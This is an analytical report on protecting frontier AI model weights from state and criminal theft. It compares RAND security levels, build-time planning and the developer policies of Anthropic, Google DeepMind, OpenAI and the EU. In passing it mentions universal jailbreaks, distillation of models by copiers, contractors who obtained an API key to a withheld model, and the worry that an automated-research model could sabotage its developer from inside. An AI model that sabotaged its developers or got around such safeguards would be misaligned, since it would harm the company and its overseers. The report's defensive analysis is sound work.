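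How much lower depends on how good the copies are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House's Michael Kratsios as saying that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A model can match another on public tests and still be worse at the work a state cares about. The copier also has to wait for each new model to come out, and developers can interfere with the copying. The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers and share information with each other, because a campaign spread over several providers may not look suspicious to any one of them.

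### What is left of one company's case for SL5

When several companies can match a model and anyone can question it over the internet, one company's defences against a billion-dollar operation (SL5) would often do little to keep the technology from a determined state. The state could instead go to a weaker rival, a supplier, a talkative researcher or the public version of the model. SL5 would still protect the company's own investment.

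The case is much stronger for an unreleased model. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and if the model is well ahead of the others, attackers can't steal an equivalent from another developer. Thiergart and colleagues have this situation in mind. Their main use case for SL5 is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, which they expect to get more value from running the model internally than from selling access to it. This also weakens one of the main practical objections to SL5, that a completely isolated network can't serve customers.

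Even if a lab isolates its model weights, someone who learns how it built the model could try to build another, although that would take time and a great deal of computing power. If staff discuss the training method freely, isolating the weights only delays a capable rival. That delay may still be worthwhile if the model is improving quickly.

A company can also reduce the number of possible thieves without reaching SL5. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that this is worth doing whenever it matters how many groups, and which ones, have a powerful model. SL4 might leave only a few states able to steal the weights. If those states guarded what they stole, the outcome would be much better than if any competent criminal group could publish the model.

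Companies depend on each other for the rest of the benefit. In the five-company example, the first company to improve raised the chance that all five would hold out by about 6 percentage points, while the last raised it by almost 9. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, also lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, staffing and facilities that SL5 needs, as a way to protect America's AI assets as a whole. A company that paid for SL5 on its own would have good reason to support such a programme, or a rule that also bound its rivals, because their weaknesses would otherwise waste much of its spending.

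## Should a developer prepare before it becomes a top priority?

SL5 makes most sense for a developer with an unreleased model well ahead of everyone else's. A developer without such a model today may have one in two years, and a completely isolated data centre could take longer than that to build. If the developer waits to start building until a state would spend a billion dollars to steal its model, it will finish too late.

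This timing problem revives an old objection to planning by priority, which is that defenders should plan around a hostile state's capability and ignore guesses about its intentions. Intentions are secret and can change within months. In a crisis, for example, the US Director of National Intelligence can move any item to the top of the American priority list. Capability changes more slowly, because a state needs years to train specialists and build up access, and outsiders can see at least some of that happening.

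### Planning against capability

Defence analysts have long used the rule that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the American political scientist J. David Singer, whose version was slightly different:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies the two estimates, the perceived threat falls to zero if either estimate does. Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted states to reduce capability by transferring their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War ended instead through the loss of intent when the Soviet Union fell.

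The short version of the rule, capability times intent, leaves out the words "perception" and "estimated", which matter to a defender. Suppose a developer scores a state's capability at 10 and its intent at 0.1, which gives a perceived threat of 1. If the true intent is 0.9, the real threat is nine times as large as the developer thinks, even though its estimate of capability was accurate.

That is a good reason to distrust estimates of intent, but estimates of capability can be just as bad. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how American intelligence agencies leaned towards the worst plausible case during the early Cold War. They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more military preparation than necessary. In December 1957 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental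 missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They also projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. Some errors went the other way, including an underestimate of Soviet medium bombers.

The missile forecast failed partly because the agencies did not know how hard Soviet leaders would push production, which depended on the leaders' intentions. Planners focus on capability to avoid guessing intentions, but they can't avoid it entirely, because forecasting a state's capability several years ahead requires guessing what the state will choose to build.

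Another mistake is to infer an adversary's intentions from its capabilities. Garthoff reports that when Soviet nuclear forces grew in the late 1970s and early 1980s, American estimates again tended to attribute offensive intentions to the Soviet Union. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how American and British governments had judged the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, and found that intelligence agencies relied heavily on counting the adversary's weapons, which they were good at. Political leaders gave more weight to their own theories and to impressions from personal meetings. A developer would make the agencies' mistake if it concluded that a state was planning a top-priority operation (OC5) against it because the state could mount one.

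In 2001 the American military made capability the official basis of its planning, focusing more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary might be. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) explained that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the methods an enemy might use. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) called this approach "intellectually lazy" because planners no longer had to study a real enemy and the particular problems of fighting it.

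Even so, the review did not call for preparing for everything an enemy could do. It said that "resources are always finite" and called for forces that could defeat attacks in any two regions at overlapping times and win a decisive victory in one of them. The number two came from a judgment about how much war to expect and how much risk to accept, not from enemy capability.

A developer can't give its payroll system, its old chatbots and its most advanced model all the protection needed to stop a billion-dollar operation. It can use a state's capability to work out what such an operation might look like, but it still has to judge which of its assets would attract one.

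Preparing for the worst case also has drawbacks besides expense. In 1978, Garthoff published a list of ten common fallacies in judging Soviet intentions. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) revisits the list and notes that measures meant for the worst case may fail against a lesser threat or do harm. For example, a network that runs only thoroughly reviewed software may get fixes for well-known flaws late, which would help an ordinary criminal who had found a way in.

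### What the British government assumes

The British government considers both attackers' capability and their intent when deciding how well to protect each document it produces. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (last updated 5 August 2024), officials put information into one of three tiers based on how much damage a leak would do and how much interest attackers are likely to take.

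| Tier | Attackers the policy expects | Protection it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | A broad range, including activists, criminals and states | "Proportionate rather than guaranteed protection" |
| SECRET | Capable states, sophisticated state-sponsored groups and some organised criminals | Enhanced controls, including against attacks tailored to the target |
| TOP SECRET | Advanced hostile states that make this material a priority | Extremely high assurance against all threats |

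For TOP SECRET material, the policy assumes that "advanced hostile state actors will prioritise compromising this classification". It also assumes they will spend heavily over long periods and combine human sources with technical attacks, which is close to RAND's description of a top-priority operation. For OFFICIAL material, the policy accepts that foreign intelligence services may sometimes use advanced methods, and says the government may have decided not to pay for assured protection against them. The same foreign service could therefore attack all three tiers, but the government expects it to put different amounts of effort into each.

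The government can do this without seeing any other state's list of targets. It looks at its own documents and assumes that hostile states will most want the ones whose loss would do the most harm. That is a sensible approach when other states' intentions are secret, but it works less well when what would do the most harm isn't what those states most want. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.3 Working at TOP SECRET* defines the tier by exceptionally grave damage combined with the most capable attackers. The biology model in the previous section could help an amateur make a pathogen, but no leading state much wanted it, so it would meet only the damage half of that definition.

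An official can also mark a new document TOP SECRET immediately, because the government already has the secure networks and vetted staff to handle it. A developer that reclassified a model as a top-priority target would have no system secure enough to hold it.

### Build time

*Build time* is the time from deciding on a protection to having it in place. If a protection takes two and a half years to build, a developer deciding on it today should plan for the priority a state is likely to give the developer in two and a half years. The priority the state gives the developer today determines only how good the developer's existing defences need to be.

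Thiergart and colleagues drafted the SL5 standard for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Contributors to the standard include OpenAI's chief of information security and Anthropic's deputy chief, though according to the draft they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The standard focuses mainly on how long security measures take to build, and its first version, dated March 2026, covers only those a developer must plan years in advance. The task force wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

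| Measure in the draft | Why it needs an early start |
|---|---|
| Windowless rooms with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices | Builders have to include the shielding and a separate power supply in the original construction |
| AI chips that protect the weights even if attackers control the computer around them | Chipmakers take years to develop such features and take requests only while designing the chip |
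| Staff vetting at five levels, with interviews and intensive monitoring at the top | The developer needs a trained vetting team, and perhaps legal powers that only a government has |
| Screening of all outside data for hidden attacks on AI models | Researchers don't yet know how to do this reliably against a skilled attacker |

Money can't always make up for a late start, as the chip requirement shows. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and that commercial chipmakers don't try to defend against physical attacks. A developer that wants better-protected chips in 2029 has to persuade a chipmaker well before then to make them.

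The draft's only triggers are capability thresholds that developers set for themselves, not intelligence about a state's plans. Its main case is a lab that automates its own AI research, which may happen soon. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. As in the British system, the defender monitors its own assets to infer what attackers will want. This gives much earlier warning than waiting for signs of an attack, provided the developer can forecast its own progress.

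In an invented example, a developer in January 2027 faces only routine state operations (OC4). It expects that by July 2029 it will have a model that does most of its AI research, and that a leading state will then make the developer a top priority. A suitable data centre takes 24 months to build and equip, and moving the weights, staff and daily work into it takes another six months.

| Plan | Starts building | Building ready | Starts moving in | Full protection | Time as an under-protected top priority |
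|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now and move in early | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2029 | July 2029 | None |
| Build now but wait to move in | January 2027 | January 2029 | July 2029 | January 2030 | 6 months |
| Wait to build | July 2029 | July 2031 | July 2031 | January 2032 | 30 months |

If the state becomes interested a year early, in July 2028, the first plan leaves the developer exposed for a year. That is still much better than waiting to build, which would again leave it exposed for 30 months.

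The forecast could also be wrong in the other direction, and no state might ever make the developer a top priority. To see how confident the developer should be, take the research company from the previous section. Four extra layers of defence would cost it $1 billion and save about $1.8 billion on average against a top-priority operation, or $590 million against a routine one. If *p* is the chance that the company becomes a top priority, the expected saving in billions of dollars is

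1.8*p* + 0.59(1 − *p*)

This exceeds the $1 billion cost once *p* is above about one in three. The company should therefore start building even if it thinks it will probably not become a top priority, as long as the operation would come before a building started later could be ready.

However, states also need time to prepare. The top-priority operations RAND describes last years, and a state that suddenly wants a developer's weights has to find people, study the company and perhaps recruit someone inside. If that takes 18 months, a developer that waited until July 2029 would face its first serious attempt in January 2031, with 12 months of weak protection left rather than 30. This is the best argument for waiting, but it holds only if the developer promptly notices the change in the state's interest and the state starts from nothing.

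### Access that waits

By the time a state makes a company a top priority, it may already have access from earlier operations. A routine operation in 2027 might steal little of value but leave the state with a hidden way into the company's network, or a friendly relationship with a junior engineer. If the state keeps that access, it can use it in 2029, when the company matters more and the engineer may have been promoted. The company's priority to the state in 2027 would therefore be a poor guide to the damage the operation eventually does.

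There is good evidence that states keep access in this way. The SolarWinds attackers could leave a backdoor dormant on networks they had not yet used. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Suppose a state mounts one routine operation against a developer every July from 2026 to 2028. Each operation has a 20% chance of gaining lasting access, and any access gained has a 70% chance of surviving each year undiscovered. The state then has about a 28% chance of still having access in July 2029. If the developer searches its systems thoroughly enough to cut the yearly survival rate to 30%, that chance falls to about 8%.

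Searching for intruders takes far less time to set up than a new data centre, so a developer can start well before it becomes a top priority for attackers. The search also protects the later investment in the data centre. If a state has already compromised the people and computers involved in designing the data centre and bringing in its software, it may have access before the model weights arrive.

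Retained access is another reason for a developer not to base its present defences on its present priority alone. In the example, SL4 might be enough in 2027 to protect what a thief could take that year, but too weak to stop an attacker from gaining access that becomes valuable two years later.

### Would SL5 work, and who would pay?

Nevo argued in 2025 that the United States would be years away from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if national security depended on it. Nevo also argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

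Nevo proposes a government programme to develop the tools for SL5 now, so that industry or the agencies can decide later whether to use them. The essay calls this "optionality". DARPA, the military's research agency, would work on rewriting insecure software and proving that code behaves correctly. Other agencies would help screen staff, map the chip supply chain and share intelligence about threats to AI companies. Teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and borrowed insider credentials, to find weaknesses before a foreign state does.

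The data centres would be the most expensive part. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilots that run models without training them, and finally full-scale sites that the government would own and run with private partners. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo expects companies to underinvest without government help, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

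That spending is hard to justify with confidence because RAND's experts disagreed. Some thought SL3 was already enough, and others thought nothing could stop a top-priority operation. If either group is right, SL5 is a waste of money.

Some of the disagreement concerns the measures that take longest to build. RAND reports that opinions differed widely on *side-channel attacks*, in which a spy learns what a computer is doing from its power use, stray radio signals or similar leaks. The shielded rooms in the SL5 draft are largely meant to stop these attacks. A developer that doubts the attacks are practical will see little reason to build the rooms, and it can't easily add them later if it is wrong. Experts also disagreed about whether any attacker has many zero-days available.

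The break-even calculation above assumed that the extra layers work as planned. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance of this, a 25% chance that the company's existing defences would have been enough, and a 25% chance that nothing would have stopped the attackers. The expected saving then halves, so even a company certain to become a top priority would save only about $910 million, less than the layers' $1 billion cost. Doubts about whether SL5 works can therefore matter more to a company than doubts about whether a state will make it a top priority.

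The result is different if a theft would also do $40 billion of damage to the public. Against a top-priority operation, the layers would then prevent about $4.6 billion in expected damage, despite the doubts about whether they work. But if they cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, they would again cost more than the expected damage they prevent. Nevo's figure of tens of billions is for national facilities that several companies could share, so the price per company is unclear, and the case for SL5 depends heavily on that price.

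Pilot facilities are useful partly because they could settle some of these arguments. If government attackers repeatedly tried to steal from a small site, the results would show whether the shielding and isolation were worth the cost before anyone built the large version. But the pilots would take time that a developer expecting to automate its research by 2028 may not have.

### The cost to research speed

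SL5 would slow research as well as cost money. Under the draft standard, the machines that hold the most sensitive weights may run only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively on those machines, as many people do in machine-learning research. At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area.

Training a model across several sites would be especially awkward. The draft caps how much data can leave each group of machines holding the weights, and anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites might train in parallel and exchange updates once a day by carrying storage devices between them. They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe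 enough to use instead.

To limit the slowdown, the draft puts experiments on a separate part of the isolated network with looser rules. An AI model could write and run experimental code there, in confined environments, without waiting for full human review. Much of a lab's daily work might continue at a reasonable speed if it didn't need direct access to the protected weights. Some research does need that access, including work on how a model represents information internally.

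A rough calculation shows how much slowdown might be tolerable. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a hostile state's own AI companies, and a theft would wipe out that lead. With four layers of defence, a top-priority operation has a 24% chance of success within a year, and with eight it has about a 6% chance. The extra layers therefore save 1.1 months of lead on average. If SL5 slows the developer's research by 20%, the developer loses 2.4 months of progress over the same year, which is more than the layers save. The loss would equal the saving at a slowdown of about 9%.

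A developer with a longer lead can accept a larger slowdown. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. For a lead of two years, the same calculation would justify a slowdown of more than a third. The calculation leaves out the harm a stolen model might do to the public, which would justify an even larger slowdown. It also leaves out the advantage domestic rivals would gain if only one developer slowed down.

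If the developer in the dated example could somehow adopt SL5 in January 2027 and worked 9% more slowly until July 2029, it would lose 2.7 months of progress before any state had made it a top priority. To avoid such a loss, the task force and Nevo both want to separate building SL5 from switching it on. The developer would pay for construction early, because spending more later can't make up for lost time, and would accept slower research only when the threat justifies it. Nevo argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That is mostly right, although the engineers who design a secure data centre could have been working on something else.

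A developer under pressure from competitors may also keep finding reasons to delay the switch. Each month of delay would preserve some research speed, while the added risk of theft would be invisible. A threshold set in advance, which someone outside the company could check, would make delaying harder.

### Is partial protection worth buying?

If full SL5 is years away and may not work, the case for adopting any one of its measures depends on whether attackers have to get past that measure or can go around it.

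If attackers must defeat several layers in turn, with a 70% chance at each, every extra layer cuts their overall chance by 30%. A fifth layer therefore helps even if the developer never adds another. But if attackers can try two separate routes to the weights, one with a 90% chance of success and one with a 50% chance, their overall chance is 95%. Closing the second route completely, at great expense, lowers that only to 90%. For the same reason, a shielded room adds little protection if engineers can still copy the weights to a laptop.

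Nevo says that each of the proposed actions would improve security on its own. This seems right for screening staff, auditing software and hunting for intruders, which help against criminals and routine operations as well as the largest operations. The claim is less convincing for shielding and tamper-resistant chips, which mainly stop attacks that few groups would try while easier ones remain available. A developer that can afford only some of SL5 should generally start now with screening, auditing and hunting for intruders. It can still leave room to add the other measures later by choosing a site where it could add a shielded building and by giving chipmakers its requirements while they are still designing.

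The British policy makes a similar case for OFFICIAL material. The government doesn't guarantee that this material will be protected, but still tries to make it a "hard target" by blocking well-known techniques and looking for signs of advanced ones. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.5 Considerations for Security Advisors* also warns that nobody can assure information protected at one level against the threats expected at a higher one. This warning applies equally to a developer with half of SL5 in place.

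Partial protection could also help in an emergency. Nevo suggests that the small pilot sites could house a model if its developer discovers only after training that securing it is critical. Such a site couldn't train the next model and might serve only a few government users, but it could be ready years before a full-scale one.

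## Which attackers do AI developers say they defend against?

None of the largest developers has promised to stop a top-priority state operation (OC5), with or without a new data centre, and they promise much less in their published policies. A developer can describe the attackers it plans for by capability, such as a group able to find its own zero-days, or by priority, such as a state that has singled the company out. Developers usually base the level of protection on either how dangerous the model is or which attackers they expect, and most start with how dangerous the model is.

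### Anthropic's line in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The names are easy to confuse with RAND's, but ASL-3 doesn't cover quite the same attackers as RAND's SL3.

The ASL-3 security standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It also covers Anthropic's own employees, with a large exception. It covers state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which Anthropic says means no novel attack chains. It excludes state programmes that "specifically target us", for example through novel attack chains or a compromised insider, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and could build new attacks from zero-days.

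Priority is therefore part of the definition, because ASL-3 can cover or exclude the same state depending on whether that state has specifically targeted Anthropic. The threshold is low, since even a routine state operation (OC4) counts as specific targeting on any reading. Anthropic did not promise protection against a $10 million operation or a $1 billion one under ASL-3, so it had no need to distinguish between them.

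The wording also runs together two things that can come apart, whom a state is attacking and how.

| | Known techniques | Novel attack chains |
|---|---|---|
| **State attacks many organisations at once** | Covered | Unclear: neither clearly covered nor on the list of exclusions |
| **State specifically targets Anthropic** | Excluded on a literal reading | Excluded |

The attackers in the SolarWinds campaign used a new backdoor. When they chose to pursue a customer, that customer would have moved from the top row of the table to the bottom row without knowing it.

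The contractor i-Soon sent fake sign-in pages to specific people at specific organisations. Read literally, Anthropic's standard does not cover such an attack if a state is behind it, but a login system that stops a corporate spy's fake page will also stop a state's. The standard therefore makes more practical sense as a promise to defend against particular techniques than as one that depends on who has targeted whom.

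### Why Anthropic left states out

Anthropic's stated reason is that it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That reason does not depend on how likely a state is to attack.

Anthropic's ASL-3 was meant partly for a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from such help. Anthropic expected to need the next level, ASL-4, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It also required at least ASL-4 security, described as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries", for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress.

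The rule, in effect, was to defend a model against the people it would make more dangerous. This avoids the mistake, discussed earlier, of treating a thief's interest as a measure of public harm. Its weakness is that the thief and the eventual user may be different people. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and a 10% chance of then passing them to a terrorist group or losing them to one, which makes a 1% chance overall. If Anthropic's defences hold the group's own chance of theft to 0.5%, the state that Anthropic excluded is the likelier source of the group's copy. If the state guards its copy well and the group has only a 2% chance of getting it, the overall chance drops to 0.2% and the exclusion looks reasonable. The rule therefore depends on how carefully thieves guard stolen weights, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

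### Insiders with access

Anthropic introduced the large exception for employees in version 2.2, in May 2025. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. Anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. The standard would therefore exclude a resentful engineer with no foreign backing or special skill if the job came with access to those systems.

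Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the company's reasoning about a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards generally) than through theft, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, its main worry was a model that sabotages the company from inside, which requires no theft.

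This is only partly convincing. As a rough calculation, if 200 employees could copy the weights and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 2%. That may well be smaller than the chance of a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic couldn't recall the weights once an employee had published them, whereas it can fix a jailbreak.

The change also means that a developer could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. RAND puts insiders in the same category as crime syndicates (OC3), so a system at SL3 should stop most attackers of both kinds.

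A control aimed at one class of attacker can also hinder others. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and early limits on how much data can leave the systems that store them. RAND recommends a hardware version of such limits at SL4. Limiting outgoing data slows a foreign intelligence service as well as a criminal, although Anthropic only promises to stop the criminal.

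### A recommendation in place of a promise

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

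The justification is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others continue without strong ones, the least careful developers determine how fast the technology advances. The earlier example of five companies with equivalent weights partly supports this argument, because the first company to improve its security did little to keep the technology from a state. The example offers less support when one company's model is far ahead, because a state could not steal an equivalent elsewhere.

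For now, the recommendation for the lowest weapons threshold is actually more modest than Anthropic's own practice. It asks developers for precautions against opportunistic theft, while Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. At higher thresholds the order reverses. Version 3.4, from July 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" in two cases:

- A model could replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team now needs to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.
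- A model could automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up.

In the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects to look for unconventional ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical development work centrally and have AI check the logs for security threats and suspicious insiders. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched the moonshot projects. These projects may eventually produce better security than SL4, but committing to do the research doesn't commit the company to any level of protection.

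A developer following the recommendation for automated research would have to argue that stealing the weights would not make even users backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would set security to match the strongest plausible attackers. "Strongest" refers to capability, and "plausible" leaves some room for priority, although Anthropic gives no method for deciding which attacks are plausible.

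It is hard to see how this leads to SL4, which RAND designed to withstand routine operations by leading agencies. A leading state that learned of a model able to replace a developer's whole research staff would surely consider more than a routine operation. The draft SL5 standard, to which Anthropic's deputy chief of information security contributed, recommends SL5 for much the same kind of model. Anthropic may have conluded that SL5 isn't feasible, since RAND doubted whether any developer could reach it. Anthropic also qualifies its recommendation with "likely" and "roughly", which leaves it room to go higher.

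Anthropic also says that parties bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. This fits Anthropic's focus on harm, because a thief who had to use the model safely would presumably do less damage with it. But a government can accept rules on how to use AI and still want a foreign company's model. If it stole the model, the company would still lose what it had spent on training.

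### When the thresholds apply

Version 3.4 sets a demanding trigger for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition does not apply if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, however much slower progress would have been without it.

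These are reasonable tests of whether AI progress is about to accelerate out of control, but they are a poor guide to when a state would start to want the weights. A model that gave a lab 18 months of progress in 12 would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress, but it would be very attractive to a government whose own companies were behind. A developer that waited for the threshold before starting to build its protection could be a top priority for state attackers for years before that protection was ready.

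Anthropic's firmest commitment is better timed, because it would apply roughly when Anthropic was most likely to be a top-priority target. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it says it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. While Anthropic had that lead, a state couldn't get comparable weights from anyone else. But Anthropic would need clear evidence about competitors that keep their best models secret, and it concedes that it often won't know whether a scenario applies.

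Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking ability. In 2025 the company listed it as a capability to investigate but did not set a required level of security for it, and it is not among the four risks in the current policy. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is an obvious target for theft by an intelligence agency.

### From "need not" to "cannot"

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, covers the risk report that Anthropic published that month. According to the commentary, the report describes the company's ASL-3 protections as aimed at cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains remain out of scope.

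The reason has changed, however. In 2025 Anthropic argued that it didn't need to stop such states because the model would not make them much more dangerous. In August 2026, according to the blog, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently meet that standard. The public could ignore the gap if the 2025 argument held, but if a model would be dangerous in a state's hands and nobody knows how to protect it, somebody has to decide whether to build it anyway.

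The commentary also explains why Anthropic expects the problem to get worse. New computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, and models improve faster than defences do. Anthropic also expects thieves to want the weights more as tighter customer checks and defences against distillation close off easier ways to get at its models' abilities. It tested its distillation defences by training other models on transcripts of its own model's answers. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

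This is a good argument about priority. If distillation makes a model's weights less valuable to a state, blocking distillation makes them more valuable again. A developer that succeeds in blocking it should therefore expect more serious attempts to steal its weights, but Anthropic has not expanded its list of in-scope attackers to reflect this.

The report also lists ten security controls, including the two-person rule and a requirement that staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten. Redacting them is sensible if they would help a thief, but outsiders can't tell how much the caveats weaken the controls.

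### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can automate it. The level depends on how dangerous the model is, and RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, so choosing a level doesn't require working out who might want the model.

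For a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons, Google recommends at least SL2, which should stop a single professional. Anthropic's ASL-3 addresses a similar danger but is meant to stop organised crime and terrorist groups, which are much stronger and have much larger budgets. Google's actual security may be much better than the minimum it recommends.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High requires security controls such as restricted access and audits. OpenAI says it will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections. OpenAI does not tie either standard to a RAND level, so an outsider can't easily tell whether its controls should withstand a routine attack by a state.

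The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to having developers state which attackers they prioritize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed this voluntary code, which companies can use to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory must set a security goal that identifies the attackers its protections should stop, including outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The goal must take account of what the company's models can do now and may do later. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief has little reason to steal an exempt model, and its theft would do little extra harm.

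| Policy | What sets the level | Attackers in scope | Targeted state operations | How it describes attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, ASL-3 (May 2025) | Danger of the model | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights | Excluded | By capability and priority |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, company plan (February 2026) | Danger of the model | At least those in ASL-3, plus research on stopping the best-resourced attackers | No commitment to stop them | Mostly by capability |
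| Anthropic, version 3.4, industry recommendations (July 2026) | Danger of the model, then the strongest plausible attackers | From small teams up to leading states | About SL4 at the higher thresholds | By capability, with some room for priority |
| Anthropic's risk report (August 2026), as the security blog describes it | Existing ASL-3 protections | Cybercriminals, activist hackers, corporate spies | Excluded if they use novel zero-day chains | By capability |
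| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Danger of the model | Those that RAND assigns to each level | Routine ones only, for automated AI research | By capability |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Danger of the model | Not tied to RAND's categories | Not specified | Mainly through a list of controls |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Danger of the model and expected attackers | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | Included if the developer expects them | Partly by expectation, which is close to priority |

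### Where the companies stand

The best public information on actual security is still the *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is second-hand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) repeats the claim that both companies are "at or just below level three", which Faisal attributes to two people familiar with the matter. But Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below level three.

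The headlines were about China, but the difference between "at" and "below" SL3 concerns criminals. A crime syndicate or a well-resourced terrorist organisation might be able to steal the weights of a system below SL3. If the model could help amateurs make weapons, this risk may matter more than whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

Anthropic fairly objects that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Someone outside the company can't test whether each layer of defence would hold on its own. But this objection mainly concerns whether Anthropic has reached SL3. The company largely agrees with its critics about state attackers, since it said in August that it could not stop the more sophisticated ones. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders could also explain part of the dispute, because a company that met its own standard might still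 look "just below" SL3 to a reviewer using RAND's.

### The attackers they expect

Officials and former officials think that states are interested in these companies, judging by Brianna Rosen's warning about the reported levels and the American agencies' advisory on Chinese distillation.

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024, and Anthropic named David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, to an advisory council in 2025. These appointments are only weak evidence of which attackers the companies worry about, because both companies sell to the American government and could have made the appointments for that reason.

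None of this shows which category of operation the companies face. Distillation is cheap, and Chinese companies could do it without help from spies. Rosen described what a capable state could do but didn't report how many people any state had assigned to the job. The lack of a confirmed theft doesn't show which category they face either.

Attackers with modest resources are easier to see. According to the security blog's account of the August report, in April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody reached the weights.

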